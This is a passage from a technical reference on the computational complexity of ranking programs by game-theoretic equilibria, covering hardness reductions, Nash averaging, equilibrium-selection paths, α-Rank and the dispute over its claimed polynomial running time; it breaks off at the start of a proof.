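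Truth values that don't satisfy the formula don't give an equilibrium. If both players mix "x true" with "y false", the second clause is false, and either player can earn 2 instead of 1 by switching to that clause's strategy. The variable strategies ensure that each variable gets an equal share of the probability in equilibrium. If one player chose "x true" with probability 0.7 and "y true" with probability 0.3, the other could earn 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from the strategy for y.

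The game has no other equilibria. When neither player uses f, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and to at most 0 if either uses a variable or clause strategy. They add up to −4 if the players give the same variable opposite values. If either of these lower totals occurred with positive probability, at least one player would average less than 1 against the opponent's strategies other than f, and would gain by switching to f. The strategy f also does at least as well as any of the four value strategies (such as "x true") when the opponent plays one of those four, and strictly better when the opponent plays f. So if one player uses f with positive probability, the other should always use it, and then so should the first.

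The game therefore has one equilibrium for each way of satisfying the formula, plus the one in which both players always choose f. This formula gives three equilibria. Adding the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y) leaves no values that satisfy the formula, so only the equilibrium at f remains.

With n variables, the payoffs 1, 2 and −2 become n − 1, n and n − 4. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a game with 701 strategies per player and 491,401 profiles. The payoff table fits easily on a laptop, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the input.

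The game has a second equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. The same is true of having an equilibrium that avoids f, or one with a total payoff of 2(n − 1). Some equilibrium uses "x true" exactly when the formula has a solution with x true. Counting the equilibria is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

The later version of the reduction also shows that the best total payoff in equilibrium is hard to approximate. If the formula has no solution, the only equilibrium pays 2ε in total, where ε can be arbitrarily small. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a millionth of the highest total equilibrium payoff. This result covers algorithms that must return an exact equilibrium but may return one with a lower payoff than the best.

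The ranking itself is NP-hard to compute under the highest-total rule. If the formula has a solution, f earns n − 1 against the chosen equilibrium and ties for first place with other strategies. If it has none, f earns ε, every other strategy earns 0, and f ranks first alone. Finding just the top-ranked strategies is therefore enough to solve satisfiability.

*The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) shows that similar questions are NP-hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1 and both players have the same options. One such question is whether some equilibrium gives unequal probabilities to the strategies it uses. These games are not zero-sum, because both players can win at once.

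### Nash averaging in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria give the same payoffs. Any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and a mixture of two equilibrium strategies for the same player is also an equilibrium strategy. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) used these properties in a rating method called Nash averaging.

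The method starts from the probability P_ij that program i beats program j, and converts it to log odds, A_ij = ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)). These are the payoffs of a game in which two players each choose a program. To pick one equilibrium, the method solves:

- maximise −Σ p_i ln p_i, subject to
- Σ_i A_ji p_i ≤ 0 for every program j (no program beats the mixture on average)
- Σ p_i = 1, with none of the p_i negative.

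The first line is the entropy of the mixture, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. A program's rating is its average log odds against an opponent drawn from the chosen mixture.

The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave. If two different mixtures both had the highest entropy, their average would also be an equilibrium strategy and would have even higher entropy, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. The problem is convex and has only one unknown per program, so standard solvers can approximate the solution to any desired precision in polynomial time.

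Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the method with three programs that behave like rock, paper and scissors. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time (log odds of 4.6). The equilibrium gives each program probability 1/3, and all three get a rating of 0. Now suppose someone enters a second copy of C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C₁ | Against C₂ | Plain average | Nash average |
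|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| **C₁** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average now ranks B first only because C, the program B beats, appears twice. In every equilibrium, A and B each keep probability 1/3, and the two copies of C share the remaining 1/3 in any proportion. The entropy is 1.10 if one copy gets the whole share and 1.33 if they split it evenly, so the rule chooses the even split and gives each copy 1/6. All four ratings are 0.

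The rule's drawback is that ratings can jump when results barely change. Suppose program P beats Q 82% of the time, Q beats R 82% of the time, and P and R are almost even. If R wins slightly more than half of its matches against P, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If R wins slightly less than half, P beats both of the others, the equilibrium uses only P, and Q's rating drops to −1.5. Balduzzi and colleagues proved a weaker kind of stability. If every measured log odds is within ε of the true value, an equilibrium of the measured game is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true one. This limits the error in payoffs but not in ratings, so the evaluator may need many more matches between P and R to determine Q's rating.

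They also applied the idea to published scores of 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. One player chose agents and the other chose the games hardest for them. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They used an ordinary linear-programming solver, which returns an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy. The tie holds for any equilibrium, because an agent that appears in one equilibrium of a zero-sum game earns the top score against every equilibrium choice of Atari games. The ratings of lower-ranked agents could depend on which equilibrium the solver returned.

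### Following a path to one equilibrium

Nash averaging does not extend directly to the cooperative card game. Always using A and always using B are both equilibrium strategies there, but a half-and-half mixture of them is not. The equilibria therefore do not form a convex set over which an algorithm could maximise entropy.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing an equilibrium by gradually changing an easy game into the real one. At t = 0, players respond only to fixed prior beliefs about what the others will do. As t rises to 1, their payoffs depend less on those beliefs and more on what the others actually do. In almost all games, a single path of equilibria leads from the starting point to one equilibrium of the real game.

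In the card game, suppose both players initially believe that their partner will use A with probability q. The expected score is then 2q for A and 1 − q for B, so both players start with A if q > 1/3 and with B if q < 1/3. Later changes only strengthen that preference, so the path ends with both players still using the strategy they started with. An evaluator who drew q uniformly at random would rank A first in two-thirds of runs and B first in the rest. For a reproducible ranking, the evaluator has to fix q or report how often each equilibrium comes up.

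Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) that finding the equilibrium at the end of such a path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. They encoded the version of End-of-the-Line in which the task is to find the end of one particular path. The result covers every method of finding the selected equilibrium, including those that do not follow the path. There is also no known quick way to check that a proposed equilibrium is the selected one, so such a ranking would be hard to audit.

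The value of t can also decrease along the path, so a program that only increases t would lose the path at the first reversal. Goldberg and colleagues constructed games in which t moves back and forth between values below 1/4 and above 3/4 exponentially many times.

Choosing the start at random does not avoid the difficulty for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which also follows a path. The algorithm starts from a chosen strategy of either player, so a game with k strategies per player has 2k possible starts. Goldberg and colleagues built games in which every one of these starts leads to an equilibrium that is PSPACE-hard to find. But their theorem about Harsanyi and Selten's method assumes starting beliefs that are fixed in advance, so it does not show how long the path from random beliefs usually is.

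### Rules in recent rating methods

Methods for rating programs still need a unique answer in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. α-Rank gets one from the long-run behaviour of a random process. Other methods choose an equilibrium, or at least part of one.

In 2022, Luke Marris and colleagues proposed extending payoff ratings to correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The equilibria of either kind form a convex set, so an evaluator can select the one with maximum entropy by convex optimisation, as in Nash averaging. However, the optimisation has one unknown per profile. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that the selection also changes when someone adds copies of a program, because maximum entropy then spreads the probability differently.

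For Nash equilibria, the 2022 proposal was another path-following method, which leads to the limiting logit equilibrium. At temperature τ, each player chooses a strategy with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where payoff is the strategy's average payoff against the other players' choices. When τ is very large, all strategies are about equally likely. Lowering τ towards 0 traces a path to a single equilibrium in all but exceptional games.

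Copies of a program can change where this path leads. In the original card game, both players start at 50–50. At τ = 1 they use A about 80% of the time, and the path ends with both always using A. If the pool contains three copies of B, the starting point gives A a probability of 1/4. At τ = 1 the players then use A about 17% of the time, and the path ends at B, so adding two copies of the worse program reverses the ranking.

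*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by changing the starting point. It scores the similarity of two strategies using the average squared difference between their payoffs over all profiles, with exact copies scoring 1. It then replaces ordinary entropy with a measure that is highest when each group of copies has the same total probability. In the card game, A again starts at 1/2 and the three copies of B share the other half, so the path ends at A.

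Their algorithm approximates the path by lowering τ in steps and, at each step, minimising a function that measures how far the players are from a logit equilibrium. The algorithm could fail if the path doubled back, and each minimisation is a non-convex problem with no general guarantee of speed. The results of Goldberg and colleagues do not cover the logit path, but they suggest that PSPACE-completeness may be a general feature of path-following methods.

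The choice of equilibrium also matters in practice. In a three-player game built from 500 prompts and 17 language models, Liu and colleagues compared their selected equilibrium with 127 others. Theirs was risk-dominant, roughly the safest choice for players unsure which equilibrium the others would use. They report that the method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that larger games would be difficult.

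Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium. For any probability distribution over profiles, they calculate how much a player would gain on average by committing to a given strategy while the others followed the distribution. A linear program finds a distribution that minimizes the largest of these gains. The strategies that prevent the largest gain from going lower get that gain as their rating, and the algorithm repeats this for the rest. Several distributions may solve the linear programs, but they all give the same ratings, and adding copies of a strategy does not change the ratings.

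In the card game, this rule ranks A and B equally, although a pair of As scores twice as much as a pair of Bs. If the distribution puts probability s on both seats using A and 1 − s on both using B, the average score is 1 + s. Committing to A changes a player's score by s − 1, and committing to B changes it by −2s. The larger of these changes is smallest at s = 1/3, where both equal −2/3. Putting any probability on mixed pairs would only make it larger. Marris and colleagues argue that the equilibria their rule selects tend to have high payoffs, but here the average score is 4/3, whereas it would be 2 if both players always used A.

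They describe the ratings as computable in polynomial time, which is correct for a game whose payoffs are all listed. The algorithm solves at most one linear program per strategy, with one unknown per profile in each program. A three-player game with 500 prompts and two lists of 17 models needs at most 534 programs with 144,500 unknowns each. For the ring of 20 market stalls, each program would have as many unknowns as the linear program for finding a correlated equilibrium, which is far too many to solve.

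## α-Rank and its claim to run in polynomial time

An evaluator can also get a single ranking without choosing an equilibrium. One way is to model a random process in which players keep changing strategies, and rank the strategy profiles by how much time the process spends in each. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed such a method, *α-Rank*, and recommended it for large games, where they saw little hope of using Nash equilibria. Papadimitriou had helped prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

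They also doubted that Nash equilibria describe what players end up doing. Most models of learning do not reliably settle at one, and many cycle or behave chaotically. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) cites a later proof that for at least one game, no such model leads to Nash equilibria from every starting point.

### Populations that copy success

α-Rank replaces each player with a population of m individuals. Individuals play against members of the other populations and never against their own. Almost all the time, everyone in a population uses the same strategy, so the state of the whole system is a strategy profile. Occasionally one individual, a mutant, switches to a random strategy. Mutations are so rare that the new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before another one appears anywhere.

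Suppose the new strategy's payoff is Δ higher than the old one's against the strategies the other populations are using. When a user of the old strategy meets a user of the new one, the first copies the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), and the second copies the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(αΔ)). The parameter α, called the ranking intensity, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying.

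Dividing one probability by the other shows that the number of mutants is e^(−αΔ) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. This ratio stays the same however many mutants there are, so their number behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin at a time at fixed odds. The standard formula for that problem gives the chance that a single mutant takes over, known as the fixation probability:

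ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0.

With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a new strategy takes over with probability 0.096 if its payoff is 1 higher than the old strategy's, 0.02 if the payoffs are equal, and 0.0007 if its payoff is 1 lower.

### The card game worked by hand

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fill in a table of every player's payoff in every profile, from recorded matches or by running new ones.
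2. Build the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each profile to each other profile. With k strategies per player, N(k − 1) changes by a single player are possible. Each is equally likely to be tried, and it succeeds with probability ρ(Δ).
3. Compute the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the process spends in each profile.
4. Sort the profiles by their shares.

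In the cooperative card game, two copies of program A score 2, two copies of B score 1, and a mixed pair scores 0. Let AB be the profile in which the first seat uses A and the second uses B. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the transition matrix is:

| From | To AA | To AB | To BA | To BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AA** | 0.99999 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| **AB** | 0.0906 | 0.8615 | 0 | 0.0479 |
| **BA** | 0.0906 | 0 | 0.8615 | 0.0479 |
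| **BB** | 0 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.9993 |

For example, the second seat in AB can raise its score from 0 to 2 by switching to A. The process tries this switch half the time, and the switch succeeds with probability 0.181, so the probability of moving from AB to AA is 0.0906.

In the long run, the process must enter AA as often as it leaves. The profiles AB and BA have equal shares by symmetry, so the share of AA times 0.000005 equals the share of AB times 0.0906. With unrounded numbers, AA's share is 18,034 times that of AB. The same calculation gives BB 134 times the share of AB. The shares add up to 1, so AA, in which both seats use A, ranks first with 0.992, followed by BB with 0.007 and the mixed profiles with 0.00006 each.

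These ratios satisfy ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^(α(m − 1)Δ) for any Δ. If all players receive the same payoff u in each profile, as in the card game, each profile's share is therefore proportional to e^(α(m − 1)u). This means α-Rank orders the profiles of a fully cooperative game by payoff, and an evaluator could get the same ranking by sorting the table.

Every fixation probability is positive, so the process can eventually get from any profile to any other and has exactly one stationary distribution. Two profiles can still tie. In one example from Omidshafiei and colleagues, two people want to go out together but prefer different events, and each of the two profiles in which they meet gets probability 0.5.

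Symmetric two-player games allow a smaller version of the method, with one population and one state per program. A mutant's chance then depends on the difference between the two players' payoffs when its program meets the old one. This version can rank programs differently because it never uses the scores of a program paired with its own copy. Those scores are all 0 in symmetric zero-sum games, so leaving them out does no harm, but they are the main information in a cooperative game. In the card game, both partners in a mixed pair score 0, so Δ = 0 and the two programs tie at every value of α. The example code in the *α-Rank* documentation for OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games, uses one population if it finds that a two-player game is symmetric.

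### Choosing α

The size of α changes the scores considerably, even in the two-population version of the card game:

| α | Share of AA | Share of BB | Share of each mixed profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.266 | 0.253 | 0.241 |
| 0.01 | 0.423 | 0.259 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The order of the profiles is the same in every row, but in other games it can change with α. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. When α is very small, payoffs hardly matter and the population uses each strategy about 1/3 of the time. In a middle range of α, it uses paper most often. When α is large, it again uses each strategy 1/3 of the time. The game's only Nash equilibrium uses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16.

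The official ranking is the one at large α. How large α must be depends on the payoffs, since only the products αΔ enter the formulas. Recording scores in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as multiplying α by 100. "α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" therefore suggests starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. The paper calls this a heuristic, and there is no guarantee that the ranking won't change again at a larger α.

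The journal version of *α-Rank* warns that an arbitrarily high α can cause numerical problems, and the card game shows one way this can happen. At α = 1, the process leaves BB about once in 3 × 10²¹ steps. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits, so a computer rounds the probability of staying in BB to exactly 1. It does the same for AA, and a standard solver may then be unable to compute how the process divides its time between AA and BB.

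### What the ranking has to do with sink equilibria

The response graph of a game has one point for each profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can make the change by switching strategy and does at least as well afterwards. In the card game, arrows lead from AB and BA to both AA and BB, and no arrow leaves AA or BB. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. The card game has two, {AA} and {BB}. Every finite game has at least one, because a path along the arrows cannot keep reaching new profiles forever.

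Hakim and colleagues explain that Goemans and co-authors introduced sink equilibria in 2005 to measure how much players lose by acting selfishly. The original definition used only arrows to a player's best available responses, according to *Preference graphs* (2025). Omidshafiei and colleagues use the term Markov-Conley chain for a random walk inside a sink of the graph with all the arrows, and describe sink equilibria as a similar idea.

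When α is large, a change almost always succeeds if it raises the player's payoff and almost never succeeds if it lowers it. The process then follows the arrows until it reaches a sink equilibrium. If α were infinite, the process could never leave that sink, and a game with several sinks would have several stationary distributions. A large but finite α allows rare escapes, and their rates determine how the process divides its time among the sinks. In the card game, leaving AA lowers a player's payoff by 2 and leaving BB lowers it by only 1, so the process spends nearly all its time at AA.

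Hakim and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote α-Rank, choose among sinks by a different rule. They score each sink by the probability that play ends there, given a distribution of starting points and players who move along arrows with probability proportional to the gain. From a mixed profile of the card game, play goes to AA with probability 2/3 and to BB with probability 1/3. If all four profiles are equally likely starting points, AA gets 7/12 and BB gets 5/12. Under both rules, the same profiles can survive, but their scores are very different.

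Neither rule gives any weight to the mixed Nash equilibrium of the card game. At the crossing with two drivers, α-Rank gives each of the two pure equilibria a weight of 0.5, and again gives the mixed one none.

At large α, the ranking depends mainly on the direction of each arrow rather than the size of the gain, so the unequal payoffs in rock-paper-scissors don't affect the final scores. This also makes the ranking sensitive to nearly even results, as it is in Nash averaging. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, each program gets 1/3 if R wins slightly more than half of its matches against P, but P gets everything if R wins slightly less than half.

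Copies of a program can also change the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and someone enters a second copy of C. In the single-population version, mutants that beat A now appear twice as often, while those that beat B or C appear as often as before. At large α, B gets a share of 2/5 and the other three programs get 1/5 each. Omidshafiei and colleagues criticise Elo ratings because copies of weaker programs can inflate them, but their method lets B gain in much the same way.

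### Three statements about running time

Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the cost of α-Rank in three ways, which refer to very different quantities:

| Their wording | Size with 6 players and 4 strategies each | Size with 20 players and 8 strategies each |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial in "the total number of pure strategy profiles" | 4,096 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |
| Polynomial in "the total number of pure strategies" | 24 | 160 |
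| "Scales tractably in the number of agents" | 4 programs or 6 players | 8 programs or 20 players |

The abstract's statement about profiles is correct. The stationary distribution solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per profile, and the paper gives a bound that is cubic in the number of profiles, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time on a listed game. The bound applies to one value of α, and the sweep repeats the calculation for each value.

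Hakim and colleagues find the sink equilibria of a listed game even faster. For each player, they hold everyone else's strategies fixed and sort the player's own strategies by payoff. They then link each strategy to the next one up, with an extra link back for ties, which preserves every route through the response graph with far fewer arrows. The algorithm takes nearly linear time in the length of the payoff table. They also note that the problem is PSPACE-complete for games described by local tables, such as the ring of market stalls.

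The statement about pure strategies appears later in the paper. It is correct for the version with one population, where the states are the strategies, but it cannot be correct in general, because the algorithm outputs a score for every profile. With eight strategies per player, each additional player adds eight strategies to the total but multiplies the number of scores by eight. An algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the number of strategies would therefore not have time to output every score. The sentence is probably missing a word, since it is a conclusion from the cubic bound, which concerns profiles.

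The claim that the method "scales tractably in the number of agents" is true for any fixed number of players if "agents" means the strategies under evaluation, as it does in the paper's glossary. It is false if "agents" means players. With 50 programs to choose from for each seat, adding a fifth seat to the poker table multiplies the cubic bound by 125,000.

A reader could easily take "agents" to mean players. The same sentence of the abstract claims that α-Rank also scales to interactions among more than two participants, and the introduction gives poker as an application where the number of agents can be large.

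The α-Rank paper contrasts its polynomial bound with the PPAD-completeness of finding a Nash equilibrium. As with other alternatives to Nash, the contrast is fair for two-player games that have many strategies and are not zero-sum, but it means little for games with 20 players. Correlated equilibria can also be computed in polynomial time from the same table, so the contrast does not distinguish α-Rank from them.

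The algorithm's description also leaves unclear whether the table is part of the input. The first step allows the evaluator to build the table by running simulations, and if those runs count toward the running time, α-Rank takes at least k^N steps. *αα-Rank* (Yang, Tutunov and colleagues, 2020) bases its rebuttal on this ambiguity.

### Why a sparse matrix does not help enough

Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that the transition matrix is almost entirely zeros, because only one player changes strategy at a time. Their example has six players with four strategies each, so the matrix has 4⁶ = 4,096 rows, one for each strategy profile. From any profile, each player can switch to three other strategies, or the profile can stay the same, so each row has at most 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 non-zero entries. That makes at most 77,824 non-zero entries out of about 16.8 million, which matches the 99.5% sparsity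 they report.

This saves a great deal of memory and time at that size, but there is still one row for every profile. Keeping four strategies and adding players gives:

| Players | Profiles | Entries per row | Zeros in the matrix | Entries to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 56% | 112 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 19 | 99.5% | 77,824 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 31 | 99.997% | 32.5 million |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 61 | 99.99999999% | 6.7 × 10¹³ |

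The percentage of zeros rises with the number of players because the matrix grows as the square of the number of profiles, while the number of nonzero entries grows only slightly faster than the number of profiles. At eight bytes per entry, the nonzero entries alone would take up about 540 terabytes for 20 players.

Sparsity can also save less time than expected. A common method starts from a guess and applies the sparse matrix repeatedly until the shares settle. In the card game at α = 0.1, the process leaves AA only about once in 100,000 steps, so correcting a poor guess takes many repetitions. At the larger values of α that the ranking requires, this method can become useless even with four profiles, and the evaluator then needs a solver that does not follow the process step by step.

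### The games they tested

Apart from a few textbook games, the paper contains six tests:

| Game | Players | Programs per player | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, variants of AlphaGo | 2 (symmetric) | 7 | 7 |
| Chess, versions of AlphaZero | 2 (symmetric) | 56 | 56 |
| Simulated football | 2 (symmetric) | 10 | 10 |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 4 | 64 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 4 | 256 |

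The 56 chess programs were snapshots of one system, AlphaZero, at different points in its training. The final snapshot ranked first, with a score of 0.39. One taken 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. The maximum-entropy equilibrium used in Nash averaging also mostly favoured recent snapshots, but it ranked some of them differently from α-Rank.

Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game in which each player holds one card. The four programs for each seat came from rounds 0 to 3 of a training procedure. In the four-player game, the best profile used the round 3 program in three seats and the round 2 program in the last, and scored only 0.08. The profile with the round 3 program in every seat came fifth, with 0.06. To find the best program, an evaluator still has to combine the scores of many profiles, because this version of α-Rank ranks profiles rather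 than programs.

With 256 states, the cubic bound is about 17 million operations, which take a computer well under a second. These tests show that α-Rank gives usable rankings in small games with up to four players, but they provide no evidence that it scales to many players.

α-Rank needs the least computation for symmetric games with two players. Ranking 1,000 chess programs would require 499,500 pairings but only 1,000 states, so playing the matches would almost certainly take longer than computing the ranking. Games with three or four players are manageable if the pools are small. For four-seat poker with a pool of 50 programs, there are 6.25 million states, and the transition matrix has about 1.2 billion non-zero entries, which take up about 10 gigabytes.

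Symmetry can also make some games with many players feasible to evaluate. If the seats are interchangeable, profiles that differ only in who sits where have equal shares, so the evaluator can merge them into one state. This reduces the poker table to 292,825 states. For 20 market stalls that all follow the same payoff rule, where only the number of stalls charging each price matters, merging reduces the number of states from 1.15 × 10¹⁸ to 888,030. Merging helps less when each stall competes only with its neighbours, because then it matters which stall charges which price.

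### The claim in later work

In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), several of whom also wrote the original α-Rank paper, used α-Rank to train programs as well as to rank them. They built on policy-space response oracles, a method that plays the current programs against one another, solves the resulting meta-game, trains at least one new program for each player to do well against the solution, and repeats the cycle with the larger pool. Earlier versions had usually solved the meta-game for a Nash equilibrium, which works well for two-player zero-sum games. Muller and colleagues used α-Rank's distribution instead.

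Muller and colleagues called α-Rank "tractable to compute in general-sum, many-player settings" in the abstract of their September 2019 preprint (general-sum games need not be zero-sum). In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, they wrote instead that it "applies readily to general-sum, many-player settings", which makes no claim about computing time. However, α-Rank has kept its reputation for handling large games, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) still presents it as a method for large-scale interactions.

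"Many-player" in the poker experiments meant three to five players. The researchers measured progress by the total amount players could gain by deviating from the current solution. In two-player poker, training with α-Rank reduced this gain about as fast as training with an exact Nash equilibrium. With more players, the exact equilibrium was too hard to compute, so they compared α-Rank with an approximate method instead. The two performed similarly in Kuhn poker, and α-Rank was the fastest of the methods they tried in three-player Leduc poker. They also tested randomly generated games, the largest of which had five players with 30 strategies each, or 24.3 million strategy profiles. In those games the computer could generate the payoffs without playing any matches.

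The number of players matters even more during training, because each player's pool of programs keeps growing. If each player gains one program per round, a game with five players has 3.2 million profiles after 20 rounds, and the next round adds 884,101 more to simulate. With ten players, there would be about 10¹³ after 20 rounds.

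## The argument that α-Rank is NP-hard

The main rebuttal to α-Rank's claim of polynomial running time came from Yang and colleagues at Huawei and University College London. They pointed out that such a claim means little without a specified input, and that Omidshafiei and colleagues had not specified one. They conjectured that finding α-Rank's top-ranked profile is NP-hard. They also estimated that running the method for 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars.

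The paper is right about the input. Its reasoning does not support the conjecture that α-Rank is NP-hard, although a more precise version of the conjecture has a short proof. Its cost formula gives about $72,000 rather than a trillion dollars.

### The missing input

In their outline of α-Rank, Yang and colleagues mark the inputs as "unspecified" and list the players' strategies and a simulator. They reason that because the algorithm gets the payoffs itself, by running the simulator on every profile, its input must be a table of N × k entries that names the k strategies open to each of the N players. For 20 players with eight strategies each, that table has 160 entries. A polynomial-time algorithm would finish within (N × k)^d steps for some fixed d, but α-Rank builds a matrix with k^N rows, or 1.15 × 10¹⁸ in this example.

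They also considered whether a better way of computing the stationary distribution would help, and looked at four standard methods, including PageRank and repeated multiplication by the matrix. All four take at least about k^(N+1) steps, which is exponential in the number of players.

Yang and colleagues report that when they discussed these results with the inventors of α-Rank, the inventors replied that the input is the exponentially large payoff table. In the March 2020 version of their preprint, Yang and colleagues add that the inventors promised to clarify this in later manuscripts. They accept that with the full table as input, α-Rank's claims "are of course correct". The two groups therefore agree that the running time is polynomial in the number of profiles and exponential in the number of players, but they disagree about whether to call such a method tractable.

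The word "agents" added to the confusion. Yang and colleagues noticed that α-Rank uses it for the strategies under evaluation, and objected that this hides how much computation the method needs. Yet in a footnote they say α-Rank claims to be tractable in the number of players, when by α-Rank's own definition the claim is about the number of strategies.

### From "formally prove" to "conjecture"

In the second version of the rebuttal preprint, the authors wrote that they "formally prove" that α-Rank is NP-hard. They withdrew the paper with the third version, in late September 2019, and then reposted it with "conjecture" in place of "formally prove". The claim appears as Conjecture 3.1 in the May 2020 proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Citing the rebuttal as a proof of NP-hardness therefore relies on a claim that its authors retracted.

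Omidshafiei and colleagues posted a new version of their own preprint on 4 October 2019, a week after the withdrawal, and kept the claim in its abstract that α-Rank "scales tractably in the number of agents". Muller and colleagues dropped the word "tractable" from the abstract of their follow-up paper, but the AAMAS version of the rebuttal still quotes the earlier wording.

In his October 2020 lecture slides, *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in Games*, Yang still called the hardness result a conjecture. His reason was that the Markov chain (the random process whose stationary distribution α-Rank computes) grows exponentially with the number of agents. Earlier in the slides, he recommended α-Rank as "tractable" because its running time is polynomial in the size of the meta-game. Both statements about size are correct because the meta-game itself grows exponentially with the number of agents.

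### Cities and meta-cities

Yang and colleagues use the travelling salesman problem to explain their objection to the full table. The problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities and is NP-hard. Suppose someone calls each ordering of the cities a "meta-city", lists all the meta-cities with their lengths, and picks the shortest. The problem looks easy because the search takes time proportional to the length of the list, but preparing the list still takes exponential work. Twenty cities have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, about twice the number of profiles in a game with 20 players and eight strategies each.

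The analogy fits games with short descriptions. The 190 distances between 20 cities determine the length of every trip, just as 10,240 numbers determine every payoff in the ring of market stalls. Writing out all the trips or payoffs adds no information, and an algorithm that requires the full list as input makes the problem look easier than it is.

The comparison with the travelling salesman problem fits measured payoffs less well. The names of 50 poker programs don't determine how much each one wins in a four-player game. If an evaluator can't assume any pattern in the payoffs, the input has to list them for all 6.25 million profiles. The travelling salesman problem would be similar if the length of a trip were unrelated to the distances between cities. Finding the shortest trip would then require a full list of trips and their lengths, and it would be reasonable to measure running time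 against the length of that list.

### Why the reasoning does not show NP-hardness

Conjecture 3.1 concerns only the top-ranked profile. This is sensible because a complete ranking has k^N entries and takes exponential time just to write down, whereas a single profile is a list of N strategies.

Yang and colleagues support the conjecture by considering how long it takes to check whether a proposed profile ranks first. According to them, the problem is in NP if an algorithm can check this in time polynomial in N × k, and NP-hard if the check takes exponential time. They believe that any check would have to compute the whole stationary distribution, which takes exponential time.

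The second inference is wrong because a problem without a fast check is not necessarily NP-hard. A fast way to check a proposed solution places a problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard even though we can quickly check a proposed solution by substituting its values into the formula. Proving NP-hardness requires a reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard, and the paper does not contain one.

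The size of the Markov chain also does not show that the top profile is hard to find. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on that player's own strategy, so that an N × k table can hold every payoff. With 20 players and eight strategies each, the chain still has 1.15 × 10¹⁸ states. But the process treats the players independently, so the top profile is the one in which each player uses their best strategy, and an algorithm can find it by reading the table's 160 entries.

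An N × k table of names contains no payoffs, so in general it doesn't determine which profile ranks first. Two evaluators might have identical tables, one for poker and one for football, and need different answers. The conjecture as stated is therefore incomplete.

One way to complete it would be to fix one game in advance for each N and k, so that the table determines the payoffs. The problem would then be very unlikely to be NP-hard. There are only 400 sizes with up to 20 players and up to 20 strategies, so a list of 400 answers would cover them all. If satisfiability reduced to this problem, a fairly short list of answers would be enough to solve every formula of a given length. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP. Few researchers expect that.

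Another way is to let the algorithm run the simulator. The problem is then well defined and certainly hard, but for a different reason. In the earlier game, 20 players with eight strategies each all get 1 in one secret profile and 0 in every other. α-Rank places the secret profile first, and finding it would take about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ runs on average even if P = NP.

### A version of the conjecture with a proof

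The top-ranked profile is NP-hard to find if the input is a short description of the payoffs. The proof below, like the argument about answer sheets above, is this reference's own derivation and not a published result. As before, ρ(Δ) is the chance that a new strategy takes over a population of m when its payoff is Δ higher than the old one's. At ranking intensity α, it satisfies

ρ(Δ) / ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ).

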